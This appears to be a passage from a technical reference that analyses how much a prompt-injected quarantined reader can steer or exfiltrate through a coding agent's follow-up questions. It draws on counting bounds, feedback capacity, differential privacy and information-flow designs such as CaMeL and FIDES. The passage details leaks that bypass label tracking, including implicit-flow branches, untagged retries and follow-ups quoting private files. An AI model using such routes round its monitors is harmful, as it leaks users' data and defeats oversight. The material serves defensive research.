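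Proposition 4.6 improves the bound to r actions when the answers are deterministic, because repeating a query returns the same answer. The envelope strategy has two steps but may open any of the N envelopes, so the bound is N, which is also the number needed for certainty. For a full yes/no tree with five levels and a different question at each node, the bound is 31. For noisy answers, Theorem 4.5 alone would give 31 × 5 = 155, but one copy of each question is enough here because no path repeats a question.

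With unlimited queries, the maximum leakage is the same for adaptive and non-adaptive attackers. If every action gives the same answer probabilities for two secrets, they are indistinguishable under any strategy. A fixed list that keeps cycling through all the actions eventually separates every other pair. The ten equally likely patients in the hospital table fall into eight groups whose members are indistinguishable from each other, so no attacker can learn more than 2.92 bits, even with unlimited queries to the noisy source.

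These results are most useful when there are few possible questions. Boreale and Pampaloni also consider systems that have a short formula but accept exponentially many actions. For these, deciding whether any strategy leaks more than a given amount is NP-hard, even for strategies with a single query. A coding agent that writes follow-ups in free text has a similar problem, because it could write so many different sentences that a bound proportional to their number doesn't help.

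If the catalogue of questions is short, a designer can compute the best tree. The leakage of a strategy is the leakage of its first query plus the average leakage of what follows, so the designer can work backwards from the last round. Köpf and Basin's crude bound on the number of cases is (answers × actions)^(l+1). For 31 yes/no questions and five rounds this is 62^6, or about 57 billion, which is a lot of computation for sorting bug reports. They also suggest a faster greedy rule that picks the query that helps most at the current step, but the result isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

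### When the one who answers is the attacker

In all of these theorems, the questioner is the adversary and the system answers according to known rules. With a coding agent, the questioner is honest and the answers may come from the attacker. Boreale and Pampaloni exclude attackers who interfere with the system's messages. Other researchers study such interference as "quantitative integrity".

If the reader is truthful, the theorems apply almost unchanged, with the issue as the secret and the agent as the person trying to learn it. They then describe how useful the questions are to the agent. A fixed list with every question from a tree gives the agent at least as much information as the tree. The theorems also apply to the weaker attacker, who only writes the issue. If answers are deterministic, the number of truthful transcripts can't exceed the number of groups of indistinguishable issues,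 whether or not the agent adapts. For the hospital queries, that limit is eight.

The theorems' guarantees no longer hold once the reader lies. Extra observations reduce uncertainty only if the agent knows how answers relate to the truth, and a hijacked reader can give any answer to any question. If the hospital source lied, it could return any of 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 answer patterns to the three fixed queries, instead of any of eight. An agent that treated all 54 as information about the patient would be worse off than if it hadn't asked.

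Proposition 4.6 applies directly to a hijacked reader if we treat the attacker's full set of answers as the secret. Suppose the attacker chooses one answer for every possible question, as in Dongol's model. With 31 yes/no questions, there are 2^31 possible sets of answers. If all are equally likely, the agent learns 5 bits about the attacker's choice from the tree and 31 from the list. The list leaks at least as much as the tree, as the proposition guarantees, but here the attacker chooses the information that leaks.

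So replacing the five-level tree with its 31 questions removes adaptivity and raises the number of transcripts from 32 to 2,147,483,648, if the agent acts on every answer. The earlier examples go the same way:

| Questions | Hijacked reader, tree | Hijacked reader, list |
|---|---|---|
| Four keys | 4 transcripts | 8 |
| ZIP code and age | 8 | 18 |
| 16 envelopes | 32 | about 4.9 × 10^19 |
| Five-level tree, 31 questions | 32 | 2,147,483,648 |

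In the row for ZIP code and age, both versions ask for the same two things, but the tree offers only the ages that occur in the ZIP code just reported (three for z1, two for z2 and three for z3). A liar therefore has as many options as an honest source. The envelope tree works similarly, because once a note has named an envelope, the software can require that envelope to contain a bit.

If a defender needs a given amount of information, adaptive questions can therefore let an attacker steer less than fixed ones would, though several things weaken this conclusion.

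Most importantly, the agent doesn't have to act on every answer. If software passes on only the five answers on the tree's path, as in the earlier example with 16 files, the attacker can again choose among only 32 transcripts. Software can also reject combinations of answers that contradict each other or a trusted table, which would reduce the number of combinations for the hospital queries from 18 to 8. These checks have the same effect as a well-designed tree. But if the 31 questions are about unrelated facts, the answers can't contradict each other, so there is nothing to reject.

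The figure of 31 is also the worst case, because a tree can use the same question in several places and the list only needs it once. If there are r distinct yes/no questions, where r can be anything from 5 to 31, a five-round tree gives at most 32 transcripts and the list gives 2^r, which is also 32 when r = 5.

Extra answers can also make an attack harder. Suppose an injection controls each answer with probability 0.9, and each question goes to a fresh copy of the reader. An attacker who needs five particular answers succeeds 59% of the time. If the agent acts only when all 31 answers are consistent with each other, the attacker may need to control all 31, which would happen 4% of the time. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which is doubtful when they are the same model reading the same text. The extra answers don't help against a reader that the attacker controls completely.

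The argument compares a list of questions with a written branching plan. The results favour committing to the branching plan over flattening it into a list, but they don't show that open-ended questioning is safer than either.

### Shannon's theorem on feedback

In *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956), Shannon considered a case where the person sending the answers adapts. The sender transmits letters over an unreliable channel, learns after each one what the receiver got, and can use this feedback to choose the next letter. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit information while making the probability of error as small as desired. Shannon proved that feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, one where the chance of each distortion depends only on the current letter.

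In the coding-agent setup, the hijacked quarantined model is the sender, its answer is the symbol sent, and the privileged agent is the receiver. A follow-up question acts as feedback because the sender can tell from its wording which answer arrived.

The proof bounds the information gained from each use of the channel. Given everything received so far, the sender's next letter has some probability distribution, and the channel transmits that letter in the same way regardless of what came before. The average information gained in that step is at most the capacity C, because C is the maximum over all such distributions. After n steps the total is at most nC, however the sender uses the feedback.

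Software normally passes on the reader's answers unchanged, so k questions with b possible answers each have a capacity of k × log2 b bits. This is the earlier transcript count in different units. Feedback about what the agent received gives the reader no new information, because the agent received exactly what the reader sent.

Shannon's theorem is more informative when there is noise. A designer might have software flip each yes/no answer with probability 0.11, which reduces the capacity from 1 bit to about half a bit per question. By the theorem, follow-ups would not let the reader recover the lost capacity. But the noise would also distort an honest reader's answers, so the agent would learn less about genuine issues.

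Capacity is also a poor measure of a single attack because it describes reliable transmission over many uses, and an attacker may accept an unreliable method that works once. With five questions and an 11% chance of each answer being flipped, a specific sequence of answers still gets through intact 56% of the time, and all 32 transcripts remain possible.

Feedback can help in a short attack even when it leaves capacity unchanged. Suppose an agent asks whether an issue concerns the login code and whether it concerns the documentation, and drafts a change if it receives exactly one yes. Without feedback, the reader sends one yes and one no, and succeeds if software flips neither answer or both, which happens with probability 80.4%. If the follow-up reveals the first answer as received, the reader can choose the second answer to match, which raises the probability of success to 89%.

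### When follow-ups do add capacity

Shannon's channel model assumes that the set of possible input letters is the same every time the channel is used. A follow-up question breaks this assumption if it changes the set of allowed answers. For example, the agent might ask the quarantined model to choose from a list of 200 files only if its earlier answer was "bug report". The exchange then has memory, because earlier answers determine how much information the next one can carry.

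Shannon noted that the result extends to channels with memory if the sender can calculate the channel's state from its initial state and the letters sent. Otherwise, feedback can raise the capacity. A committed branching plan meets this condition if the attacker knows the plan and software doesn't alter the answers. The reader could then work out every question for itself, so seeing the follow-ups doesn't raise the capacity.

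Seeing the questions may let a reader convey more when the agent composes them with some randomness. Suppose the agent shuffles the options, so that 0 means "merge" half the time and "close" otherwise. A reader that answered without seeing the options would convey nothing, because its digit would be equally likely to mean either. If it sees them, it can choose the outcome, which is a full bit. *The Capacity of the Gaussian Channel with Feedback* (1970) proves that feedback at most doubles the capacity of one type of channel with memory, where the noise is Gaussian and correlated over time and the sender has limited average power. There is no reason to expect the same ceiling for questions written by a language model. The budget rule for answer sets doesn't depend on any of this, since it counts transcripts directly.

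Feedback can also help on a memoryless channel when no errors are allowed. Shannon gives an example with four input letters. One always arrives correctly. Each of the other three can produce either of two outputs, and any two of these three letters share an output. Without feedback, the sender can transmit 1 bit per use with certainty. Feedback raises this to log2 2.5, or about 1.32 bits. The sender divides the possible messages among the four letters, assigning two fifths to the reliable letter and one fifth to each of the others. Any output is then compatible with about two fifths of the messages. Because of the feedback, both sides know which messages remain, and they repeat the process on those. Ten uses can separate 1,024 messages without feedback and at most about 9,500 with it. This effect would arise for a coding agent only if something distorted the reader's answers on the way.

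Whether the exchange has a fixed length also matters. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding with feedback* compares methods for a channel that flips 11% of bits. Without feedback, a code needs about 3,000 channel uses to reach 90% of capacity. With feedback and a variable stopping time, it needs about 200 on average. If the length is fixed, feedback gives almost none of this improvement on such a channel.

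An agent that stops once it has learned enough, as in Archestra's 2025 design, runs an exchange of variable length. If software distorts some answers, the reader can tell from the follow-ups which ones were distorted and keep the conversation going until it has corrected them. A cap on the number of rounds limits how often it can do this.

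## What differential privacy proves about adaptive questions

If software deliberately randomises a reader's answers, many theorems about adaptive questioning from differential privacy can be used. Statisticians use differential privacy to publish figures about groups of people without revealing much about any one person. Analysts tend to choose each query after seeing the result of the last one, so researchers have had to prove how much a series of adaptive queries can reveal. None of the papers below deals with coding agents, so the application to them and its figures are this reference's own.

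Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, call two databases adjacent if they have the same size and differ in at most one row. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all adjacent databases x and x' and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x') ∈ S]

For a coding agent, the database is the issue's text, treated as a single row. M is the reader together with the software that randomises its reply. The condition means that replacing the text with any other text changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows rare cases where the ratio exceeds e^ε.

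Answers that reach the agent unchanged can't meet this condition. If one issue always produces a yes and another always produces a no, the ratio has a zero denominator, and Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan define it as infinite. So no finite ε describes Archestra's 2025 design. The looser version would need δ = 1, which permits anything. A language model's random word choice doesn't help either, because a hijacked reader can make one answer nearly certain. The noise has to come from software that the attacker doesn't control.

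The simplest such noise is randomised response, the random flipping of yes/no answers described earlier. Keeping each answer with probability p and flipping it otherwise gives ε = ln(p/(1-p)). With p = 3/4, every answer has a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 whatever the issue contains, so the ratio is at most 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

### Why the bounds survive follow-ups

If an agent asks k questions and each answer is ε-differentially private, the basic composition theorem gives kε for the whole exchange, whether the questions are fixed or adaptive. The probability of a transcript is a product, with one factor for each answer given the answers before it. For the same transcript under two different issues, the earlier answers are the same, so the agent asks the same next question, and the probability of the next answer differs by at most a factor of e^ε. Over k answers, the probability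 of the transcript therefore differs by at most a factor of e^(kε). If the agent picks its questions partly at random, the probability of each pick is the same for both issues and cancels out.

In the formal version, the adversary is the questioner, as in the work on side channels, and chooses each query after seeing all earlier outputs. A bound that holds for the worst questioner also holds for an honest coding agent. The hijacked reader is part of the randomised procedure, and the bound holds whatever state it keeps or strategy it follows, because the software adds fresh noise to every answer. If the issue affects the agent only through the transcript, the same factor limits the probability of any action by the agent.

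Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan also proved a bound that grows more slowly with the number of questions. For any δ' above zero, k answers that are each ε-differentially private are together (ε', δ')-differentially private, with

ε' = sqrt(2k ln(1/δ')) × ε + kε(e^ε - 1)

The proof uses the privacy loss of an answer, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two issues. The loss is never more than ε, but it is often negative, so its average is much smaller. For an answer that software keeps with probability 3/4, the loss is ln 3 three times out of four and -ln 3 otherwise, which averages 0.55. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan show that for any procedure the average is at most ε(e^ε - 1), or roughly ε² when ε is small, which accounts for the second term.

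The first term accounts for losses that exceed their average by chance. At every step, the difference between the loss and its average given the history so far has an average of zero. By Azuma's inequality, the sum of k such differences, if each is bounded, is rarely further from zero than a multiple of √k. The differences don't have to be independent, and a follow-up can change which question comes next but not the limits on its loss, so the bound also holds for adaptive questions.

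Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the best possible bound. For k answers with no δ of their own, it consists of a guarantee of ((k - 2i)ε, δ_i) for every whole number i from 0 to k/2, where

δ_i = Σ C(k,l) × (e^((k-l)ε) - e^((k-2i+l)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k, summed over l from 0 to i-1

With i = 0 this is the basic bound. Kairouz and colleagues also give a non-adaptive sequence of procedures that reaches the limit. Since an adaptive questioner can't exceed that limit, follow-ups add nothing to the worst case.

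That result is about differentially private procedures in general, and for narrower classes adaptivity can increase the total privacy loss. One such class is the exponential mechanism, a common way to randomise a choice from a list, which scores each option and picks high-scoring options more often. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, proved that the total loss can be greater when an analyst chooses these mechanisms one at a time than when they are all chosen beforehand, even with the same ε for every query. The loss from one such choice always falls within a window of width ε, while for randomised response it can be anywhere from -ε to ε. An adaptive analyst can decide where the next window lies after seeing earlier results. This changes only constant factors, and the general bounds still hold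 because they already assume the worst procedure. An agent that offers a randomised choice of files could therefore rely on kε, but not on a sharper bound for lists fixed in advance.

### Ten answers and a hundred

Suppose an agent asks ten yes/no questions, and software keeps each answer with probability 3/4 and flips it otherwise. An attacker who has hijacked the reader and wants one particular transcript gets it with probability 0.75^10, or about 5.6%, whether the questions form a fixed list or a tree, because all ten answers have to arrive unflipped. Ten coin flips would produce the same transcript about 0.1% of the time. An issue for which the reader gives the opposite answer every time would produce it about once in a million exchanges. The attacker's chance is 3^10 = 59,049 times that last probability, which is exactly the largest ratio the basic bound allows.

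The table compares the three bounds for this exchange and for a longer, noisier one. The advanced and optimal bounds use a δ' of one in a million.

| Bound on total ε | 10 questions, each answer kept 75% of the time (ε = ln 3) | 100 questions, each answer kept 52.5% of the time (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Advanced | 40.2 | 6.3 |
| Optimal | 11.0 | 4.8 |

For the ten questions, the advanced bound is nearly four times as large as the basic bound. In the form above, it can beat the basic bound only if e^ε is less than 2, which for yes/no questions means that each answer is right less than two thirds of the time. Even then, an agent would have to ask at least 28 questions at this δ'. The optimal bound doesn't help with ten questions either, because it can lower the total from 11.0 to 8.8 only with a δ of 5%.

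With a hundred very noisy answers, the advanced bound improves on the basic one. The optimal bound is lower still, which fits the plots in Murtagh and Vadhan's (2015) *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, where the advanced bound is 30–40% above the optimum. But each answer is right only 52.5% of the time. If the agent asked the same question a hundred times and took the majority answer, it would be right about 69% of the time, which is worse than a single answer that is right 75% of the time. With a total ε of 4.8, the attacker can still multiply the probability of an action by about 120.

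Adaptivity can still help an attacker below that worst-case limit. In the earlier example, the agent acts on exactly one yes out of two answers. If software keeps each answer with probability 3/4, seeing the follow-up raises the reader's chance of success from 62.5% to 75%, even though the basic bound is 2 ln 3 in both cases.

### When the noise depends on earlier answers

So far the agent could choose its questions but not the amount of noise. A real agent might want to choose both. For routine questions it could accept answers that are right 60% of the time (ε = 0.41), and after the answer "security issue" it could ask for 90% (ε = 2.2). The total ε then depends on the answers the agent receives, and the theorems above don't apply because they require every ε to be fixed in advance.

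Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) introduced two tools for this case in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. A privacy filter starts with a budget and halts the exchange before the total privacy loss can exceed it. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and gives a running upper bound on the loss.

Adding up the ε values as the agent uses them gives a valid filter and a valid odometer. The proof is nearly the same as for basic composition, because the ratio along any path is at most e raised to the sum of the ε values on that path. With a budget of 5, the example agent could ask twelve routine questions, or one routine question and two about security.

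The same shortcut fails for the advanced bound. Rogers and colleagues describe an analyst who repeats the same noisy query and stops as soon as the loss is unusually high for the number of queries so far. Such a high loss is rare at any one length, but the analyst has many chances to stop, so a bound that holds for each fixed length can fail at the length where the analyst stops. They prove that every odometer must therefore be somewhat looser. The extra factor in their own odometer is at most sqrt(log log n) for a database of n rows. A filter avoids the problem because its limit is fixed in advance. The stopping problem matters for designs like Archestra's, where the agent keeps asking until it understands enough.

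The filter that Rogers and colleagues built to match the advanced bound had large constants. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of the cost. If no answer has a δ of its own, their filter halts before

sqrt(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε_i²) + ½ Σε_i²

exceeds the budget, where the sums run over the questions asked, including the next one. For a hundred questions with ε = 0.1, this comes to 5.8, compared with about 8.7 for the filter from 2016. It is even below the 6.3 in the table, because the second term is tighter than in the formula from 2010. The proof follows the sum of the squared ε values instead of the number of questions, so it doesn't matter that the agent decides how quickly the sum grows. One of their odometers, tuned for an exchange of about this size, would read 6.2.

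Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that full adaptivity comes "at almost no loss". Work from 2026 shows that this depends on how precisely the filter tracks privacy loss. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, studied a filter that tracks the entire distribution of possible losses instead of one number per query. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, independently studied an equivalent one. This method is exact when each query's loss distribution is fixed in advance, but both groups proved that it can fail when the distributions depend on earlier answers.

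The failure occurs because the first answer can determine which follow-up gives the attacker more influence. Suppose software keeps the first answer with probability 0.75. The agent then asks either one question with answers kept at 0.8, or two questions with answers kept at 0.7. The attacker's reader always answers yes, while an ordinary issue always gets a no. Influence is the probability that the agent acts on the attacker's issue minus 1.5 times the probability that it acts on the ordinary one. Whatever rule the agent uses for acting, influence is at most 0.525 if it always asks the single question and 0.5125 if it always asks the pair. But an agent that asks the single question after a yes and the pair after a no can reach 0.546. With a budget of 0.525, a filter that checks each path separately could approve both follow-ups and miss that choosing between them this way exceeds the budget.

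Adding up the ε values has no such problem, because single numbers always have an order. Regehr and colleagues show that exact accounting is safe for every budget only if all the loss distributions, including those of combined queries, can be ranked from better to worse. Randomised responses with different noise levels fail this test once an agent combines them. But for an (ε, δ) budget and queries that treat the two inputs symmetrically, the true guarantee is worse by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. They don't know whether the factor can actually grow that fast. They also built a filter for which the extra privacy loss from adaptivity disappears on average as the queries become small relative to the budget. Their results hold for any pair of inputs, so they cover any two issue texts.

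These filters count each question's privacy loss based on its noise level, regardless of the answer. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) develops filters that instead use the loss from the actual answers. Its sequel, *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026), notes that building valid filters this way is difficult.

### Filters and answer-set budgets

Software can enforce a privacy filter the same way it enforces the earlier budget on answer-set sizes, by deducting an amount for each question before it is asked. But a budget of B bits limits how many transcripts the attacker can choose from, while a filter limits how much the attacker can change the transcripts' probabilities.

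With ten unchanged yes/no answers, the attacker can make an action up to 1,024 times as likely as ten coin flips would. If software keeps each answer with probability 3/4 and flips it otherwise, the limit falls to 1.5^10, or about 58 times (5.8 bits instead of 10). But even a harmless issue can then produce any of the 1,024 transcripts. If one transcript leads the agent to merge a pull request, an issue whose true answers differ from it in a single place will trigger the merge 1.9% of the time, and a hijacked reader can trigger it only three times as often.

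Basic composition and the additive filter hold as theorems for coding agents, but only if software adds the noise and the agent has no other access to the untrusted text. For agents that receive exact answers, they are only an analogy. Adding up a bound for each question along the path still works for those agents, but the proof has to come from counting transcripts. The square-root improvement has no counterpart there, because k unrestricted yes/no answers always allow 2^k possible transcripts.

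### What noise costs an honest user

If the software keeps each of ten answers with probability 0.75, an honest exchange also arrives intact only 5.6% of the time, and an average of 2.5 answers are wrong. To get all ten right 90% of the time, the software would have to keep each answer with probability 0.99. The total ε would then be about 45, and a hijacked reader would also get its chosen transcript through 90% of the time.

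At the same ε, randomised answers are less accurate when there are more possible answers. Suppose software randomises a choice among 200 files by keeping the reader's choice with some probability and otherwise picking one of the other files at random. At ε = ln 3, it keeps the reader's choice 1.5% of the time. Keeping it 75% of the time requires an ε of 6.4 for that one question.

No method of adding noise can avoid this while keeping the total ε small. If the total is 1, changing the issue can change the probability of any action by at most a factor of 2.7. An agent that starts work on the login code for 90% of the issues that report a login fault must then also do so at least 33% of the time for an issue about a spelling mistake. If the agent distinguished between the two more reliably, an attacker could steer it more by choosing what the issue says.

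Databases avoid this because each person is only one row among many. The standard example in Rogers and colleagues is a count of the rows that have some property. One row changes the count by at most 1, so random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough, and noise of that size hardly matters in a large database. A coding agent could use the same method to ask about many issues at once. Suppose a project has 1,000 open issues, a separate reader answers whether each one reports a login fault, and software passes on only the noisy count. At ε = 0.1, the count is off by about 10 on average. The agent could ask ten such questions, each depending on the last, and a single malicious issue would still change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 2.7. This could help an agent decide what to work on first, but it still has to read or ask about individual issues to fix anything. The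 protection also weakens with every issue the attacker posts. Ten malicious issues raise the total ε from 1 to 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000.

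## Formal proofs about agents that fix their plan in advance

The bounds from counting and from differential privacy limit how much an attacker can choose, regardless of what those choices lead to. Research on information flow starts from a stricter requirement called noninterference, under which untrusted input cannot affect protected behaviour. If two runs of an agent differ only in the text of an issue, the agent must make the same protected tool calls in both. The version for secrecy requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on the user's secrets.

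An agent that acts on an answer violates the first version. If the reader answers "bug report" for one issue and "spam" for another, and the agent drafts a fix for the first and closes the second, untrusted text has affected protected behaviour, even if both answers are true. A designer who wants the agent to use such answers has to deliberately mark them as trusted, which is called endorsement. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than other information that has influenced it. The corresponding step for secrets is declassification, which releases information that the rules would otherwise withhold.

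An agent that asks follow-up questions needs endorsement earlier than one that uses a fixed list. With a fixed list, the answers affect nothing until the agent acts, so the questions themselves satisfy noninterference. In a question tree, the first answer determines the second question. Information-flow systems track this with a program-counter label, which records what has influenced the decision to run the current line of a program. After a branch on an untrusted answer, the label is untrusted, and so is everything the agent does inside that branch, including asking its next question. The papers below prove results about agents or programs in general, and most of the application to follow-up questions is this reference's own.

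### CaMeL: branches in a program written beforehand

In CaMeL, a privileged model writes a program in advance, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its origin, passes the tags on to anything computed from that value, and checks them against a policy before each tool call. The program can branch on an answer, so CaMeL allows follow-ups that are written into the plan in advance.

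In NORMAL mode, tags track only the flow of data. If the program asks whether an issue is a bug report and uses the answer to choose between two prewritten questions, the tags on the chosen question don't show that the issue influenced the choice. STRICT mode also tags values with the conditions that control them, so the chosen question and its answer count as influenced by the issue. A policy can then block any sensitive call in that branch, including calls that the user wants.

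CaMeL has no theorem comparable to the ones below. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's creators call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. It also describes two leaks. The first uses two variables, `rich` and `tmp`, both initially true. If the account balance exceeds a threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, it then sets `rich` to false, so `rich` ends up true exactly when the balance is high. But CaMeL tags a variable only in the branch the program takes. Every run skips one of the two assignments, so the secret tag never reaches `rich`, and the program can send an email that depends on `rich`.

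The second leak comes from retries. When an attempt fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter starts another with no tags, although the new attempt depends on error messages from the failed one. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who adapts each attempt to the previous result can extract the whole secret bit by bit. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this, without a formal guarantee. SPA avoids the problem by sending nothing back to its planner.

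### FIDES: a planner that sees one answer at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system, as an alternative. Its planner is a language model that chooses each tool call after receiving the result of the last, instead of following a plan written in advance. When a result is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can have a quarantined reader extract something from the variable in a required format, but the extract also goes into a variable. To see it, the planner has to call a tool named inspect, which makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. A policy can then refuse consequential tool calls.

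Costa and colleagues propose an exception for short answers. They add the type of a value to its label and rank types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no to a choice from a list to free text. A policy may then allow consequential calls after the planner has seen an untrusted yes/no answer, because the answer carries only one bit. In their example, a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The planner sees a yes or no from the reader. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without seeing its contents.

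The planner could also respond to the answer with another question, so FIDES allows follow-ups composed during the exchange. But its labels don't show how many answers the planner has inspected. Combining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, so the conversation has the same label after twenty inspected answers as after one, even though a hijacked reader could have chosen among 2^20 transcripts. A policy that treats the label as a one-bit limit would be wrong by 19 bits, and a designer would need a separate limit on the total across the conversation.

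The formal guarantee for FIDES is explicit secrecy, which means that for any sequence of steps the agent carries out, running the same steps on different secrets would produce the same public results. The property doesn't cover why the agent chose those steps. If a secret leads the planner to call one tool instead of another, an outsider who sees the call may learn something about the secret without the guarantee being violated. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would essentially forbid publicly visible tool calls after the agent has read anything secret. So explicit secrecy still holds when the agent asks follow-ups, but it doesn't limit what the choice of a follow-up reveals.

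The exception for short answers also lacks experimental support. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and its policies stopped every attack. But they left out the enforced answer formats because most of the tasks didn't need them. They classified 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks and about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks as ones where the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads.

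### The LLMbda calculus: a theorem for every program

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on one agent design. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language with commands for prompting a model, copying or clearing a conversation, and running code the model writes. Every value and conversation has a label. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language and checked the proof with Lean, a proof assistant. The theorem covers agents that write new code as they go, so it applies to both composed and prewritten follow-ups.

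Because language models are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of results. It also allows hidden inputs to affect whether a run finishes. If two inputs look the same to an observer, the distributions of visible results differ by at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if one input always leads to a result and the other does so 90% of the time, the distributions differ by at most 5 percentage points.

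Without endorsement, untrusted answers can do little to guide a trusted planner. Once such an answer enters the planner's conversation, any code the planner writes next runs as untrusted, and the protected tools reject its calls. If a program tries to use an untrusted answer to decide whether to send another message in a trusted conversation, the interpreter stops with an error, because a missing message would also carry information.

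The endorse command is an exception. In one example, a reader sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category so that it can appear in the subject line of a reply. But endorsement has no effect inside a branch that an untrusted answer selected, because the result keeps the branch's untrusted label. To act on the answer to a follow-up, an agent therefore has to endorse the earlier answer first or wait until the branch ends.

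A second theorem shows that in programs with endorsement, secrets still do not reach public outputs, whatever the program endorses and whatever untrusted input the attacker supplies. The same exception applies for unfinished runs. The result also holds for follow-ups composed during the exchange, but it doesn't restrict which permitted actions an attacker can select.

Garby and colleagues suggest limiting that selection with a version of endorse that accepts only values from a list of n, so that each answer lets through at most log2 n bits. The programmer has to write the list into the program, because a list computed during the run would remove the limit. Prewritten questions meet this condition, but a follow-up does not if the agent invents its answer set during the run. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the limit to future work, but for prewritten questions the earlier count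 of transcripts is a proof, as long as it includes rejected answers.

Randori, an agent written in the calculus, was also tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would not normally include. Fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to block these attacks, even without labels.

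One exception occurred when CaMeL was run without its policy checks. When asked to follow the instructions in a file precisely, the planner twice wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. The attacker's file could then select any tool, even though the plan was complete before the agent opened the file. Fixing a plan in advance therefore gives little protection if its branches cover everything the agent can do.

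### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference also rules out agents that disclose information because the user wants them to. Dongol therefore compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, the software that allows or refuses each tool call. The two differ only in that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart by watching it, the attacker could also tell them apart by watching the reference agent, possibly with a different input.

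Suppose an agent sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so it doesn't violate relative security. An injection that makes the agent also send a password reset code does violate it, because the reference agent never sends one.

The comparison is about which secrets an attacker can tell apart, not how quickly. Dongol describes a reference agent that takes one guess at a secret and replies whether the guess is right. An injected agent that also sends the entire secret still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets there is a guess that separates them. A stricter version of the definition rejects this agent, but neither version measures how many bits leak. The proofs also don't cover attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as getting a coding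 agent to merge bad code.

The proofs, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, cover 25 small example agents. Ten are relatively secure, nine leak, and for the other six the verdict depends on an assumption, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Most of the secure verdicts apply only to the particular attack in the example. A more general theorem covers every plan when each injection is a single tool call. It shows that an agent is relatively secure against an attacker who can't see timing if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call.

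Three of the examples have a quarantined reader whose answers the attacker controls. In the first, the agent's plan is to give the reader the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, have it write a reply to the email, and send that reply. A hijacked reader quotes the notes in the reply. The second example adds tags like CaMeL's, so the monitor detects that the reply depends on the notes and blocks it. This agent is secure whatever the reader does, but the monitor also blocks honest replies. If the attacker can see the contents of blocked requests, the agent leaks again.

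The third example, Tagged Branch, uses the same tags, but the plan branches on the reader's answer and sends the attacker a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. Both numbers are public constants, so both pass the check. A hijacked reader can choose its answer based on the notes, so the attacker learns one bit about them from the number that arrives. The reference agent's honest reader answers from the email alone, so it never reveals that bit. The leak exists because the tags track data but not branching, as in CaMeL's NORMAL mode. STRICT mode is meant to close the leak, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

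Plans in this framework can contain questions and branches, so the framework can represent committed branching plans with follow-ups. None of the three examples asks a second question. If Tagged Branch asked one of two follow-ups instead of sending a number, the choice of question would carry the same bit about the notes. The attacker would learn that bit as soon as the agent did something visible that depended on which question it had asked.

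### When a follow-up quotes private data

A hijacked reader can use everything in a question, so a follow-up can leak private data as well as steer the agent. Suppose a company has a public issue tracker and private source code. The agent asks which file an issue concerns, and the reader answers deploy.py. The agent then quotes a line from that file and asks whether the line could cause the fault. The reader can't send the line anywhere, but it can answer yes if the line contains a certain server name and no otherwise. If the agent comments on the issue only after a yes, the issue's author learns whether the line contains that name. An answer chosen from 200 options could reveal up to 7.6 bits, if the agent's public behaviour differs for each option.

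A fixed question can also contain private data, but its author chooses which data, whereas an attacker can use earlier answers to choose what data goes into a follow-up. The reader might name deploy.py for one issue and a file of customer records for the next, so someone who keeps posting issues could work through the repository. An answer-set budget limits how much each exchange can reveal, but the attacker still chooses its subject.

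### Agents with no plan to compare

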